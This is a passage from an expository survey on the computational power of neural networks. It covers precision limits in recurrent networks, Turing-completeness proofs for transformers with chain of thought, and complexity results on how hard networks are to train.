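Digital hardware avoids gradual noise by rounding every value to a fixed number of bits. A network with D activations of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so it is a finite automaton, however long it runs and whatever its weights are. A thousand 32-bit activations allow up to 2^32,000 states, enough to store 32,000 bits of tape if the network uses every bit.

The 1990s constructions fall far short of this, because they keep the whole tape in a few activations and leave gaps between the codes. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) shows how quickly the digits run out. The library calculates the weights of a network that simulates a Turing machine from the machine's transition table, without any training. One option is Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 construction, which Bates tests on checking whether brackets are balanced. One stack holds the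 unread input and the other holds the unmatched opening brackets.

The version that takes one update per machine step writes its stacks in base 40. The software stores each stack in a 64-bit number, which has 53 bits of precision, so the initial rounding error is about 2^−53. Each pop multiplies the code by 40, and the error along with it:

| Pops in a row | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000000000001 |
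| 5 | 0.00000001 |
| 9 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.2 |

All activations lie between 0 and 1, so after ten pops the error is larger than that range. Bates therefore counts nine reliable pops, but elsewhere in the paper puts the limit at about eight. The network pops one symbol off its input stack for each bracket it reads, so eight reliable pops are enough for inputs of eight brackets.

Bates's other version takes four updates per machine step and uses base 4, so each pop uses up 2 bits of precision instead of 5.3. By the same calculation, it can do 12 pops with 32-bit numbers, which have 24 bits of precision, and could do 26 with 64-bit numbers. The faster network takes three fewer updates per step but has almost two thirds less memory.

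More precise arithmetic postpones the error, but the precision has to grow in proportion to the tape. A stack of 1,000 symbols in base 40 takes about 5,300 bits. Not every unit needs this much precision. Merrill's lecture notes report a result by Jiří Šíma on networks of threshold neurons with a few added units that have exact fractional activations. Three such units are enough for Turing completeness, and networks with fewer fall at levels of computational power between finite automata and Turing machines.

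### Why some networks can count

A stack of n arbitrary bits takes n bits of memory, but the number n takes only about log₂ n. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold a dozen stack symbols, or it can count by ones up to 16,777,216 without error.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that this matters for networks as engineers use them, with limited precision and one update per input symbol. They compared two popular designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both contain gates, units with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. For a single memory value, the update rules are:

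LSTM: new c = f × c + i × v

GRU: new h = z × h + (1 − z) × v

Here v is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and f, i and z are gates. If an LSTM sets both f and i to 1, it adds v to its old value, so it counts up when v = 1 and down when v = −1. In a GRU, the factors on h and v always add up to 1, so the new value is a weighted average of the two and stays between −1 and 1. To count within that range, a GRU has to use smaller and smaller fractions, so limited precision is again a problem. The LSTM is also more practical because its gates only need to be fully open or closed, whereas a GRU would have to hold its gates at exact values in between.

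Simple recurrent networks with S-shaped activation functions have the same weakness as GRUs. Networks of rectified linear units, whose outputs have no upper limit, can count by using two units per counter, one for increases and one for decreases. However, these networks are hard to train.

To find out whether training produces such counters, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs, each with ten memory values, on two languages. Strings in the first language consist of n *a*s followed by n *b*s, with n up to 100 in training. Strings in the second add n *c*s, with n up to 50. The negative examples had the same form but unequal numbers of each letter. Training continued until the network classified every string in a validation set correctly.

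On the first language, the LSTM worked up to n = 256, then began to accept strings with one *b* too many. The GRU began making this mistake at n = 39, well within its training range. On the second language, the LSTM was reliable up to n = 100, twice the length it had trained on, while the GRU wrongly accepted a string with 9 *a*s, 10 *b*s and 12 *c*s. On 1,000 random strings from each language, many of them near misses, the LSTM scored 100% on the first language and 98.6% on the second, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%.

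Plots of the activations showed that the LSTM used particular memory values as counters, one for the first language and two for the second. It still failed on long strings because its gates never opened completely. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, a counter goes up by 0.99 per *a* and down by 0.98 per *b*, so after 100 of each it is off by a whole unit. Weights for exact counting exist, at least as a limit, and training came close to them, but not close enough for strings of every length.

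*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) proves theorems about this comparison by analysing the limit as all of a network's weights are multiplied by an ever larger number. This scaling pushes each gate and each S-shaped unit towards one of its two extreme values. In the limit, a simple recurrent network with k units has at most 2^k states. Simple recurrent networks and GRUs then recognize exactly the regular languages, as do the threshold networks of Kleene's theorem.

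An LSTM can do only slightly more than them. At each step, the limit of an LSTM either keeps or erases each memory value and then adds −1, 0 or 1. After n symbols, each value is therefore a whole number between −n and n, so k values have at most (2n + 1)^k joint settings, which is too few to store an arbitrary string. For example, after 100 symbols, ten memory values have about 10^23 joint settings, but there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits. An LSTM of this kind therefore cannot check whether the second half of a long string is the first half in reverse, even if a marker shows the middle.

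Real networks have finite weights, and Merrill found that some learn strategies that disappear in the infinite-weight limit. Adding noise during training seemed to make such strategies harder to learn. The limit describes only what a network can do robustly. A counter also needs more bits as the input grows. An LSTM with a fixed number of bits therefore also has at most 2^(kD) states, although its counters may never overflow on the inputs it receives.

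### Layers built for speed

LSTMs and GRUs have to process their input one symbol after another, which makes them slow to train on long texts. Many newer recurrent layers, including state-space models such as Mamba, avoid this by making each update linear in the stored values:

h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + b(t)

The matrix A(t) and the vector b(t) depend on the input but not on h. Two consecutive updates are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 symbols in ten rounds. The tradeoff is that some of these layers can no longer simulate every finite automaton.

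With limited precision, Mamba cannot track parity (whether the number of 1s read so far is odd or even) over arbitrarily long inputs. Its A(t) multiplies each stored value by a number between 0 and 1. If the input consists only of 1s, every update is the same, so a stored value either moves steadily towards a limit or keeps growing in one direction. It never alternates between two values, as tracking parity requires, and with limited precision successive steps eventually become indistinguishable. If the multiplier can be −1, a layer can track parity by starting with the value 1 and changing its sign whenever it reads a 1.

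Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that no linear recurrent network with limited precision can compute parity for inputs of all lengths if its matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks particular directions. When they extended the permitted range to include negative eigenvalues in two linear recurrent designs, Mamba and DeltaNet, both learned parity.

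A layer that multiplies each value separately by a real number cannot count in threes, even with negative multipliers, because the pattern of signs can repeat after two steps but not after three. Counting in threes requires a matrix that mixes the stored values. For example, a network can keep three values, one of them 1 and the others 0, and rotate the 1 by one place at each step. This rotation is equivalent to two swaps, and each swap is a reflection, the kind of matrix that DeltaNet can apply once per symbol when it allows negative eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear networks can recognize every regular language if they can apply several such matrices per symbol. *DeltaProduct*, by Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), implements this. Using more reflections per symbol makes the layer slower but lets it track more complicated automata, and in the paper's experiments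 it also performed better on sequences longer than those in training.

A harder task is tracking the order of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. A finite automaton can do this with 120 states, one for each possible order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that threshold circuits of polynomial size and a fixed number of layers can compute everything that Mamba and similar models can, if the models' precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length. If they are right, these models cannot either, even though they are recurrent and the task needs very little memory. The number of states that a network's activations can represent is thus only an upper limit on the size of the automata it can simulate,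 because its update rule must also be able to move between those states as the automaton requires.

### More neurons instead of more digits

Chung and Siegelmann (2021) proved in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network with limited precision can become universal again if its memory grows in some other way. They attach growing memory modules to an ordinary recurrent network. Each module is a stack of neurons that hold a fixed number of digits each. The module adds a neuron to store a value when the network needs more space. When the network needs the value back, the module returns it and removes the neuron.

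The network keeps only the part of the tape near the head in its own activations and moves the rest into the modules. If each neuron can hold 12 symbols, for example, a 1,000-symbol tape takes 84 neurons. No neuron ever needs more digits, so the rounding errors that stop Bates's network after nine pops do not build up. Chung and Siegelmann show that 54 neurons with such modules can simulate a universal Turing machine. The simulation time is proportional to the machine's running time and does not depend on how much the modules already hold.

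Without the modules, the 54 neurons are a finite automaton. They act as the control unit and the modules as the tape, much as in McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 remark. The proof replaces an unrealistic assumption about arithmetic with the more familiar assumption that more memory can always be added.

The table lists what recurrent networks with a fixed number of units can recognize under each assumption. Memory can grow outside those units only in the last row.

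| Numbers in the network | Time | Languages it can recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary real weights, exact activations | Exponential | All |
| Arbitrary real weights, exact activations | Polynomial | P/poly |
| Fractions as weights, exact activations | Unlimited | All that Turing machines can recognize |
| Fractions as weights, exact activations | Polynomial | P |
| LSTM in Merrill's limit, about log n bits per memory value | One update per symbol | Regular languages and some that need counting |
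| Simple network or GRU in Merrill's limit | One update per symbol | Regular |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Regular |
| Small noise with a fixed maximum | One update per symbol | Regular |
| Gaussian noise | One update per symbol | Those that depend only on the last r symbols |
| Fixed number of bits, growing memory modules | Unlimited | All that Turing machines can recognize |

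## How transformers become universal by writing out their steps

A recurrent network carries its activations over from one step to the next, but a transformer's only lasting memory is the text, which it processes all at once in a fixed number of layers.

The text consists of tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In each layer, every token has a list of activations. For each token, attention scores how relevant the other tokens and the token itself are to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' activations. A small feedforward network then processes the result. In current language models, the average for each token includes only that token and earlier ones.

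### Why one pass is not enough

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) shows how to turn a transformer into a circuit. Each layer becomes a small circuit whose depth does not depend on the length of the text, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. If precision grows like the logarithm of the text length, the averages in attention require threshold gates, because AND and OR gates cannot count. The resulting circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth form the class TC⁰. This class includes parity, since the counting network with one hidden layer works for every length.

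A transformer with 100 layers can do a great deal of work in parallel. But if each of a thousand steps needs the result of the one before, one pass is too short unless a shortcut exists. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that depth limits the number of serial computations in one pass, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises that number to T.

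A single pass cannot be Turing complete, because it always ends within polynomial time and some computable problems take longer. Most complexity theorists also believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

### Using the text as a tape

A language model adds each token it chooses to the text and then runs again on the longer text. The weights stay the same while the text changes, so the process is a recurrent system whose state is the text. Choosing one token from a finite vocabulary discards small numerical errors, much as a threshold neuron restores a slightly wrong bit. Symbols in the text therefore aren't lost to numerical error the way the deep digits of a stack code are.

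*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by writing out the steps, without external memory. The proof used the original transformer design, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder writes the output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) used only a decoder, as most current language models do.

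In both constructions, each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves. Suppose that a machine negates a binary number in the form computers use. It flips every bit from left to right, then returns from the right and adds 1. For the input 110, it first produces 001 and then 010:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Where the symbol comes from | Token written |
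|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip | 1 | 1 | input | flip, 0, right |
| 2 | flip | 2 | 1 | input | flip, 0, right |
| 3 | flip | 3 | 0 | input | flip, 1, right |
| 4 | flip | 4 | blank | no input there | add, blank, left |
| 5 | add | 3 | 1 | step 3 | add, 0, left |
| 6 | add | 2 | 0 | step 2 | halt, 1, stay |

To write the token for step 5, the transformer needs the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol there. The latest token contains the state, which is "add". The head started on cell 1 and has moved right three times and left once, so it is on cell 3. The latest earlier step on cell 3 was step 3, which replaced the input's 0 with a 1. If no earlier step had visited the cell, the symbol would come from the input, or be blank if the cell were past the input's end. The feedforward network then looks up the machine's rule for the state "add" and the symbol 1.

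Comparing head positions is the hardest part because attention returns averages, not sums. Before step 5, the average of the four moves is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2. The transformer can also obtain 1/4 by averaging a signal that is 1 on the first written token and 0 on the others. Before step 3, these averages were 1 and 1/2. The pairs (1/2, 1/4) and (1, 1/2) differ, but both have ratio 2 because the head is on the same cell both times. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales activations to a fixed size, makes the pairs identical if the transformer applies it to each pair together with its negatives. Tokens from the same cell then get the highest attention scores, and a small bonus for later tokens selects the latest visit.

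Merrill and Sabharwal assume hard attention, which uses only the tokens with the highest score. The differences between scores shrink as the text grows, so the precision must grow like log(n + t) for n input tokens and t written ones. Pérez and colleagues also use hard attention, but with an unusual scoring formula and unlimited precision.

### How many tokens for how much power

With this construction, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing on the order of t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine needs roughly t² + n² steps to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, because each new token can draw on all earlier ones. The power of these transformers therefore depends on how many tokens they may write before answering:

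| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | What transformers can recognize |
|---|---|
| Order of log n | Only languages in TC⁰ |
| Order of n | All regular languages, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the languages in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that Turing machines can recognize |

Fixed-depth circuits probably cannot track five objects as they change places, but a transformer can do it easily if it writes down the new order after each change.

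In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that even a slightly larger token budget allows transformers to solve new problems. For example, n^1.01 tokens are enough for some problems that no transformer can solve with on the order of n. Allowing for some slack, the simulations above show only that n⁹ tokens are better than n. To sharpen this, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless filler, so that a budget that is large for the original input is modest for the longer one. If n^1.01 tokens were no better than n, this padding would imply the same for n^1.02, n^1.03 and so on up to n⁹, which is false.

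*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that transformers can decide every language in P/poly by writing out polynomially many tokens. Because P/poly contains uncomputable languages, the result requires a separate transformer for each input length.

### A window as long as the tape

In the constructions so far, the text contains the whole history of the computation. A machine that runs for a million steps on 1,000 cells of tape needs a context window of about a million tokens, most of them out of date. Li and Wang (2025) show in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a window about as long as the tape is enough. The size and precision of their transformer stay fixed.

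A transformer with a sliding context window can simulate a Post machine, which is a finite automaton with a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the automaton takes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The window works like this queue, because its oldest token drops out when the transformer writes a new one. The transformer reads the front symbol from the oldest token and the machine's state from the newest.

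The tape's contents circulate through the window, so one Turing machine step can take about as many tokens as the tape has cells. In the example, the transformer would write about a billion tokens instead of a million. Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduces the number of tokens per machine step from s, the number of cells, to s^c. The exponent c can be as small as one likes if the transformer has enough layers and attention heads. For 1,000 cells and c = 0.1, each machine step would take about 2 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

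Li and Wang prove that their transformers with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve using on the order of s tape cells, provided the input fits in the window. A window that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle is therefore enough for puzzles such as Sokoban, which need little memory but, as far as anyone knows, exponentially many steps. By simulating a universal Turing machine, a transformer with a single set of weights can run any program in the prompt. When the window grows, only the position encoding has to change, and it follows an explicit formula.

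### Counting with ordinary attention

Hard attention is an idealization. Real transformers use softmax attention, where a token's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. No weight is exactly 0, so thousands of irrelevant tokens can together outweigh the relevant one.

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) simulate Minsky's counter machines, which are finite automata with several counters that they can raise, lower and compare with 0. Each token the transformer writes names one transition of the machine. If every change is by 1, a counter's value is the number of tokens that raised it minus the number that lowered it. Attention with equal weights can compare these totals, so the transformer doesn't have to search for individual tokens.

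Without position encodings, such a transformer can recognize any language a Turing machine can if the input uses only one letter, or if its letters always come in a fixed order. For example, it can test whether a string of *a*s has prime length. The method fails for palindromes because the order of their letters matters. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a relative position encoding, which changes the attention scores for certain pairs of positions. The transformer can then turn any input into a number for the counter machine, which makes it Turing complete. They also prove that an idealized learner could extend such procedures from short inputs to long ones.

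Their transformers still differ from ordinary ones. Some units in the feedforward layers jump from 0 to 1 like threshold neurons, and the network multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the text length. Counters make the simulation very slow, as they did in Siegelmann and Sontag's 1991 network.

### What one fixed transformer cannot do

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a single transformer with softmax attention that has to handle inputs of every length.

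One of their theorems concerns a fixed-precision transformer with rotary position encoding, a common method that represents the distance between two tokens as angles. Because of rounding, these angles eventually repeat exactly. Suppose the input is 1 + 1 + … + 1. For some number C, adding C more copies of "+ 1" to a long enough sum does not change the next token. The same argument applies to each token after that, so the transformer writes the same chain of thought and the same answer for both sums, and the answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

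Another theorem holds even if the transformer computes with exact arithmetic. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which approaches zero as the text length n grows. Qiao and colleagues require each token the transformer writes to outscore the alternatives by a fixed margin. For long enough inputs, changing a single digit of a sum then doesn't change what the transformer writes, even though it changes the correct answer. The theorem does not cover a transformer that always writes the highest-scoring token, however small its lead.

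Another theorem drops the margin and applies to trained transformers whose weights have a continuous probability distribution. If the rules allow only a limited number of chains of thought for each input, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length. Whether exact transformers of this kind can be universal without such conditions is still open.

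### Adding an external memory

Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent built from transformers with finite precision can simulate any Turing machine. The agent keeps the tape and the machine's state in an external memory. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to stop. If the agent continues, a simple search tool extracts the symbols around the head, another transformer writes their replacement, and a second tool puts the replacement back into memory. A single transformer can play both roles with a suitable prompt. The precision needed depends on the machine's number of states, but not on the length of the computation.

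This works because the transformer that carries out the step only processes a short piece of text, while the tools handle the long text. But the transformer that decides whether to stop still receives the entire memory, so the proof does not fix the length of its context window.

Qiao and colleagues compared agents of this type with the same language models answering in a single response, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions. For expressions with 30 operators, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. For one model, GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors over the whole set fell from 341 to 126, but incomplete or badly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. The agents could also write far more, with up to 512 tokens for every decision and every calculation, while a single response was limited to 1,024 tokens in total. The experiment shows a practical benefit of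 working in small steps, but expressions with 30 operators are too short to test a theorem about unlimited lengths.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

The positive and negative results make different assumptions:

| Result | Attention | Precision | Window | Turing complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Whole text | Yes |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Grows like log(n + t) | Whole text | Yes |
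| Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | Grows with the tape | Yes, if the position encoding changes with the window |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, with scores multiplied by log n | Grows with the text | Whole text | Yes, with a relative position encoding |
| Qiao and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Whole text | No |
| Qiao and colleagues | Softmax | Unlimited, with a fixed margin | Whole text | No |

The scaling in Jiang and colleagues' proof matters because it can keep attention on a single token even in a long text. With ordinary softmax, a token whose score is 3 higher than all others gets about 2% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.002% in a text of a million. If the network multiplies the scores by the natural logarithm of the text length, the same token gets over 99.9% in both cases. The bound on the effect of a single token then no longer holds, and it doesn't hold for hard attention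 either.

Li and Wang's result also keeps precision fixed, but the position encoding changes with the window, so no single encoding has to cover unlimited distances. By Qiao and colleagues' definition, this gives a family of transformers, one for each window length, rather than a single transformer. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, make the same objection to most proofs that transformers are Turing complete. They compare such families to Boolean circuits, none of which is universal on its own. Kolaitis and Sengupta do not count the window length as part of a transformer, just as input length is not part of a finite automaton.

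These constructions can all be called families, but they differ greatly. The P/poly result uses a separate set of weights for each input length, which amounts to a different machine each time. Li and Wang keep the weights and recalculate only the position encoding, which is closer to adding memory to the same machine. Logarithmic precision is also a mild requirement, since 40 bits are enough to number a trillion tokens.

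Cui and colleagues show that the computational power of a deployed model with a fixed context window and fixed precision depends on what the surrounding software does when the text no longer fits. If the software replaces older text with a summary of limited length, the system is only a finite automaton and cannot, for example, check the addition of binary numbers of every length. The software can instead keep a string of unlimited length outside the window and feed it to the model from the front. If it removes one token from the front and adds one at the end at each step, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the length of the input. Letting the model add up to two tokens per step can make the system Turing complete, because the string can then grow. If the software can run arbitrary Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the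 model does.

### A language model prompted to act as a universal machine

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used the string outside the window to turn Google's language model gemini-1.5-pro-001 into a universal machine without changing its weights. They converted a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into a Lag system, which has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule for the string's first two symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

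The resulting system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Of these, 2,011 add one symbol and the other 16 add two, so the string can grow. A fixed prompt gives the model all the rules. An outer loop adds the next two symbols to the prompt, then appends the model's output to the string.

Schuurmans and colleagues tested the model on all 2,027 rules, and it gave the correct output every time. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds to make its output deterministic. Since each call contains only the fixed prompt and two symbols, the test covers every call that can occur in a correct run. So if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, a run of any length will be correct.

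The proof checks rules individually rather than running long programs, so it depends on the model always giving the same output for the same input. Moving the simulated head one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model for a string of n symbols, or 980,400 calls for 100 symbols. If the model made one random error per million calls, this move would go wrong more than 60% of the time.

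Universality also requires very little of the language model. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that the same loop makes a simple table universal if the table lists the right one or two output symbols for each pair of input symbols. The language model serves as a table with 2,027 entries, and the loop and its unlimited string provide everything else needed for universality.

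## When finding the weights is provably hard, and when it is not

Siegelmann and Sontag compile a known program into weights, and Schuurmans and colleagues write known rules into a prompt. A learner has only examples of what the program does and must find weights that do the same. How hard this is depends mainly on what the examples contain and what counts as success, and a small change to either can make an impossible task easy.

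### Gold's impossibility theorem

In the 1960s E. Mark Gold introduced a model of learning. It remained popular until the 1980s, according to Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021). The learner receives examples one at a time, each an input with its correct output, and every possible input eventually appears. After each example the learner guesses a program. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on a correct program. It has no time limit, and it doesn't have to detect when it has reached its final guess.

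Even so, Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm succeeds on every function that some program computes for all inputs. For any learner, the proof constructs a function on which it fails. The learner sees the function's values at inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and these values are 0 at first. The function that is 0 everywhere is computable, so the learner must eventually guess a program that outputs 0 on the next input, or else it fails on that function and the proof is complete. When it makes such a guess, the next value is 1, so the guess is wrong, and the values then return to 0. A function that continues with 0s forever is again computable, so the learner must again guess a program that predicts 0, and the next value is again 1. This repeats forever, so the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses and never settles on a correct program.

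The resulting function is computable, because a program can run the learner on the earlier values and follow the recipe. Some of the learner's guesses may be programs that never halt, so the main program cannot wait for one guess to finish before trying the next. Instead, it tries longer and longer runs of 0s, and in each round it runs all the guesses so far for a little longer, until one of them outputs 0.

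The function depends on the learner, since it contains the learner's own code. Another learner could identify it easily, for instance by always naming the right program without looking at the data. Gold's theorem therefore rules out a single procedure that learns every function in the class, though each function can be learned by some procedure. Papazov and colleagues note that another of Gold's theorems extends the impossibility to learners that choose their own inputs. For every function in Gold's class there is a recurrent network with fractional weights that computes it, but no training procedure that uses only inputs and outputs can find a suitable network for all of them, however long it trains.

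### What a time limit changes

A learner cannot simply list all programs in order and always guess the first one that agrees with the examples so far, because a program may run forever on some input, and the learner cannot distinguish such a program from one that is merely slow.

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, show that the strategy works once this obstacle is gone. If the target function is computable in polynomial time, the learner can abandon any candidate that takes too long. It can do this without being given the polynomial, by trying larger and larger ones. The same holds for exponential time and for any other time limit of this general form.

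Another of their theorems shows that a learner can learn every computable function in the limit, including those that are undefined for some inputs, if each example comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps the target function took. The bound may be off by a constant factor that the learner does not know. A robot could get such a bound by typing an input into a terminal and timing the answer with its internal clock.

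These learners are too slow to be practical. A Turing machine with ten states and three tape symbols has a table of 30 entries. Each entry specifies one of ten states, one of three symbols and one of three moves (left, right or stay), so there are 90 possible values for each entry and more than 10^58 (90^30) such machines. The number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states.

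### Fitting data with three neurons

Even a tiny network can be hard to train quickly. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden threshold neurons that each receive all n input bits, and a third that combines their outputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a list of input strings and the desired output for each, whether any weights and thresholds make the network correct on the whole list. Probably no algorithm can always decide this quickly.

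The proof turns a puzzle called set splitting into training data. Given some objects and some groups of them, the task is to divide the objects into two parts so that no group lies entirely in one part. For example, if objects 1, 2 and 3 form the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting object 2 in one part and objects 1 and 3 in the other solves the puzzle.

Each training input is a string with one bit per object. The all-zero string should give 1, each string with a single 1 should give 0, and each group's string should give 1. Suppose for now that the output neuron computes AND. The puzzle's solution then gives the weights. Hidden neuron A handles object 2 and has weights 3, −1, 3. Hidden neuron B handles objects 1 and 3 and has weights −1, 3, −1. Both have threshold −1/2.

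| String | Desired output | Sum at A | Sum at B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0, fires | 0, fires | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3, fires | −1, silent | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | −1, silent | 3, fires | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 3, fires | −1, silent | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2, fires | 2, fires | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2, fires | 2, fires | 1 |

Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a solution to the puzzle. A or B must be silent on each single-object string, and this sorts the objects into two parts. Suppose both members of the group {1, 2} were in A's part. Since A fires on 000, its threshold θ is at most 0. Since A is silent on 100 and 010, its first two weights are both below θ. Their sum is then below 2θ, which is at most θ, so A is also silent on 110, where the network should output 1. Blum and Rivest add three more input bits and six more examples to rule out an output neuron that computes something essentially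 different from AND.

The theorem concerns the worst case for a network of fixed size. Some training sets of this kind encode hard puzzles, but the theorem does not establish how hard it is to fit the data that people usually have. A larger threshold network can fit any list without contradictions by using one pattern detector per string, with no search for weights, but it only memorizes the list.

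Blum and Rivest give an example where a different design helps. If the output is the XOR of the two hidden neurons, fitting the data is also NP-complete, at least when inputs may take three values. The XOR depends only on the sign of the product of two weighted sums, each with its threshold subtracted. Multiplying out this product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of two inputs. A single threshold neuron that receives these products as extra inputs can therefore fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 input bits, that neuron needs 5,050 inputs.

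In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved that fitting is also NP-complete for two hidden saturated-linear units, so the difficulty does not come from the abrupt jump in a threshold neuron's output. If the number of inputs is fixed, fitting takes only polynomial time. They also point to artificial smooth activation functions with which two hidden units can fit any data, which makes it trivial to decide whether suitable weights exist. For the standard S-shaped function, they could only conjecture that the problem is NP-complete.

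With real-valued weights, the general problem is probably even harder. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen) shows that deciding whether some weights bring the total error below a given limit is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most experts expect that problem to lie outside NP. A problem in NP needs solutions that are short to write down and quick to check, and exact real weights may have no short description.

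### Finite automata and secret codes

A learner could avoid Blum and Rivest's obstacle by producing a larger network, or something that isn't a network. In 1994 Kearns and Valiant ruled this out for finite automata in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. They use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a model Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. The learner receives random strings from an unknown distribution, each with the correct label. In polynomial time it must, with high probability, produce a rule that correctly labels nearly all new strings from the same distribution. The rule may take any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

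Their proof uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. In a toy example of the RSA system, the public key consists of N = 33 and the exponent 3. To send the message 5, the sender calculates 5³ = 125 and transmits the remainder after division by 33, which is 26. The owner knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and uses these factors to compute the secret exponent 7. Dividing 26⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. In practice N has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows how to factor it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

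An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages of their own, and each code paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn that function from examples, the eavesdropper could read other people's messages.

Kearns and Valiant then simplify decryption for someone who has the key. Each example contains the public key, the code, and the results of repeatedly squaring the code and taking the remainder, which for 26 are 16 and 25. The label is the last binary digit of the message. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the key's owner only has to multiply 26 × 16 × 25 and take the remainder, which is again 5. A small Boolean formula can do this. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth had already shown that an efficient learner for finite automata would yield an efficient learner for such formulas.

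The theorem covers finite automata that read strings of length n and have at most p(n) states, for a certain polynomial p. Any polynomial-time algorithm that predicted the labels of all such automata even slightly better than guessing would break RSA. It would also factor products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and recognize remainders of perfect squares, two problems that most experts consider hard. Learning these automata is therefore hard if any one of the three problems is hard. The same holds for threshold networks with a certain fixed number of layers.

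By Kleene's theorem, recurrent networks can imitate all of these automata. Kearns and Valiant's result means that, under their assumptions, no efficient training method can find adequate weights for all of them from random examples, whatever the architecture. Typical automata may still be easy to learn. The two-state automaton for parity is easy, and few tasks contain a hidden decryption key.

The result also depends on the learner having only random examples. Kearns and Valiant point out that Dana Angluin's algorithm learns finite automata in polynomial time if the learner may also ask whether the automaton accepts particular strings. Two prefixes lead to equivalent states exactly when adding the same ending to both always gives the same answer. A learner that can ask questions can test this directly, whereas random examples rarely contain the same ending after two given prefixes. An eavesdropper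 cannot ask such questions because answering them requires the secret key.

A well-chosen set of examples can replace the questions. Papazov and Flammarion recall that Gold proved this in 1978 for finite-state transducers, automata that write an output symbol for every symbol they read. Each transducer has a set of examples, of polynomial total length, from which a polynomial-time learner can identify it. José Oncina and Pedro García later did this with an algorithm that merges states, much as states merged during training in van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network.

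### Gradient descent as a universal learner

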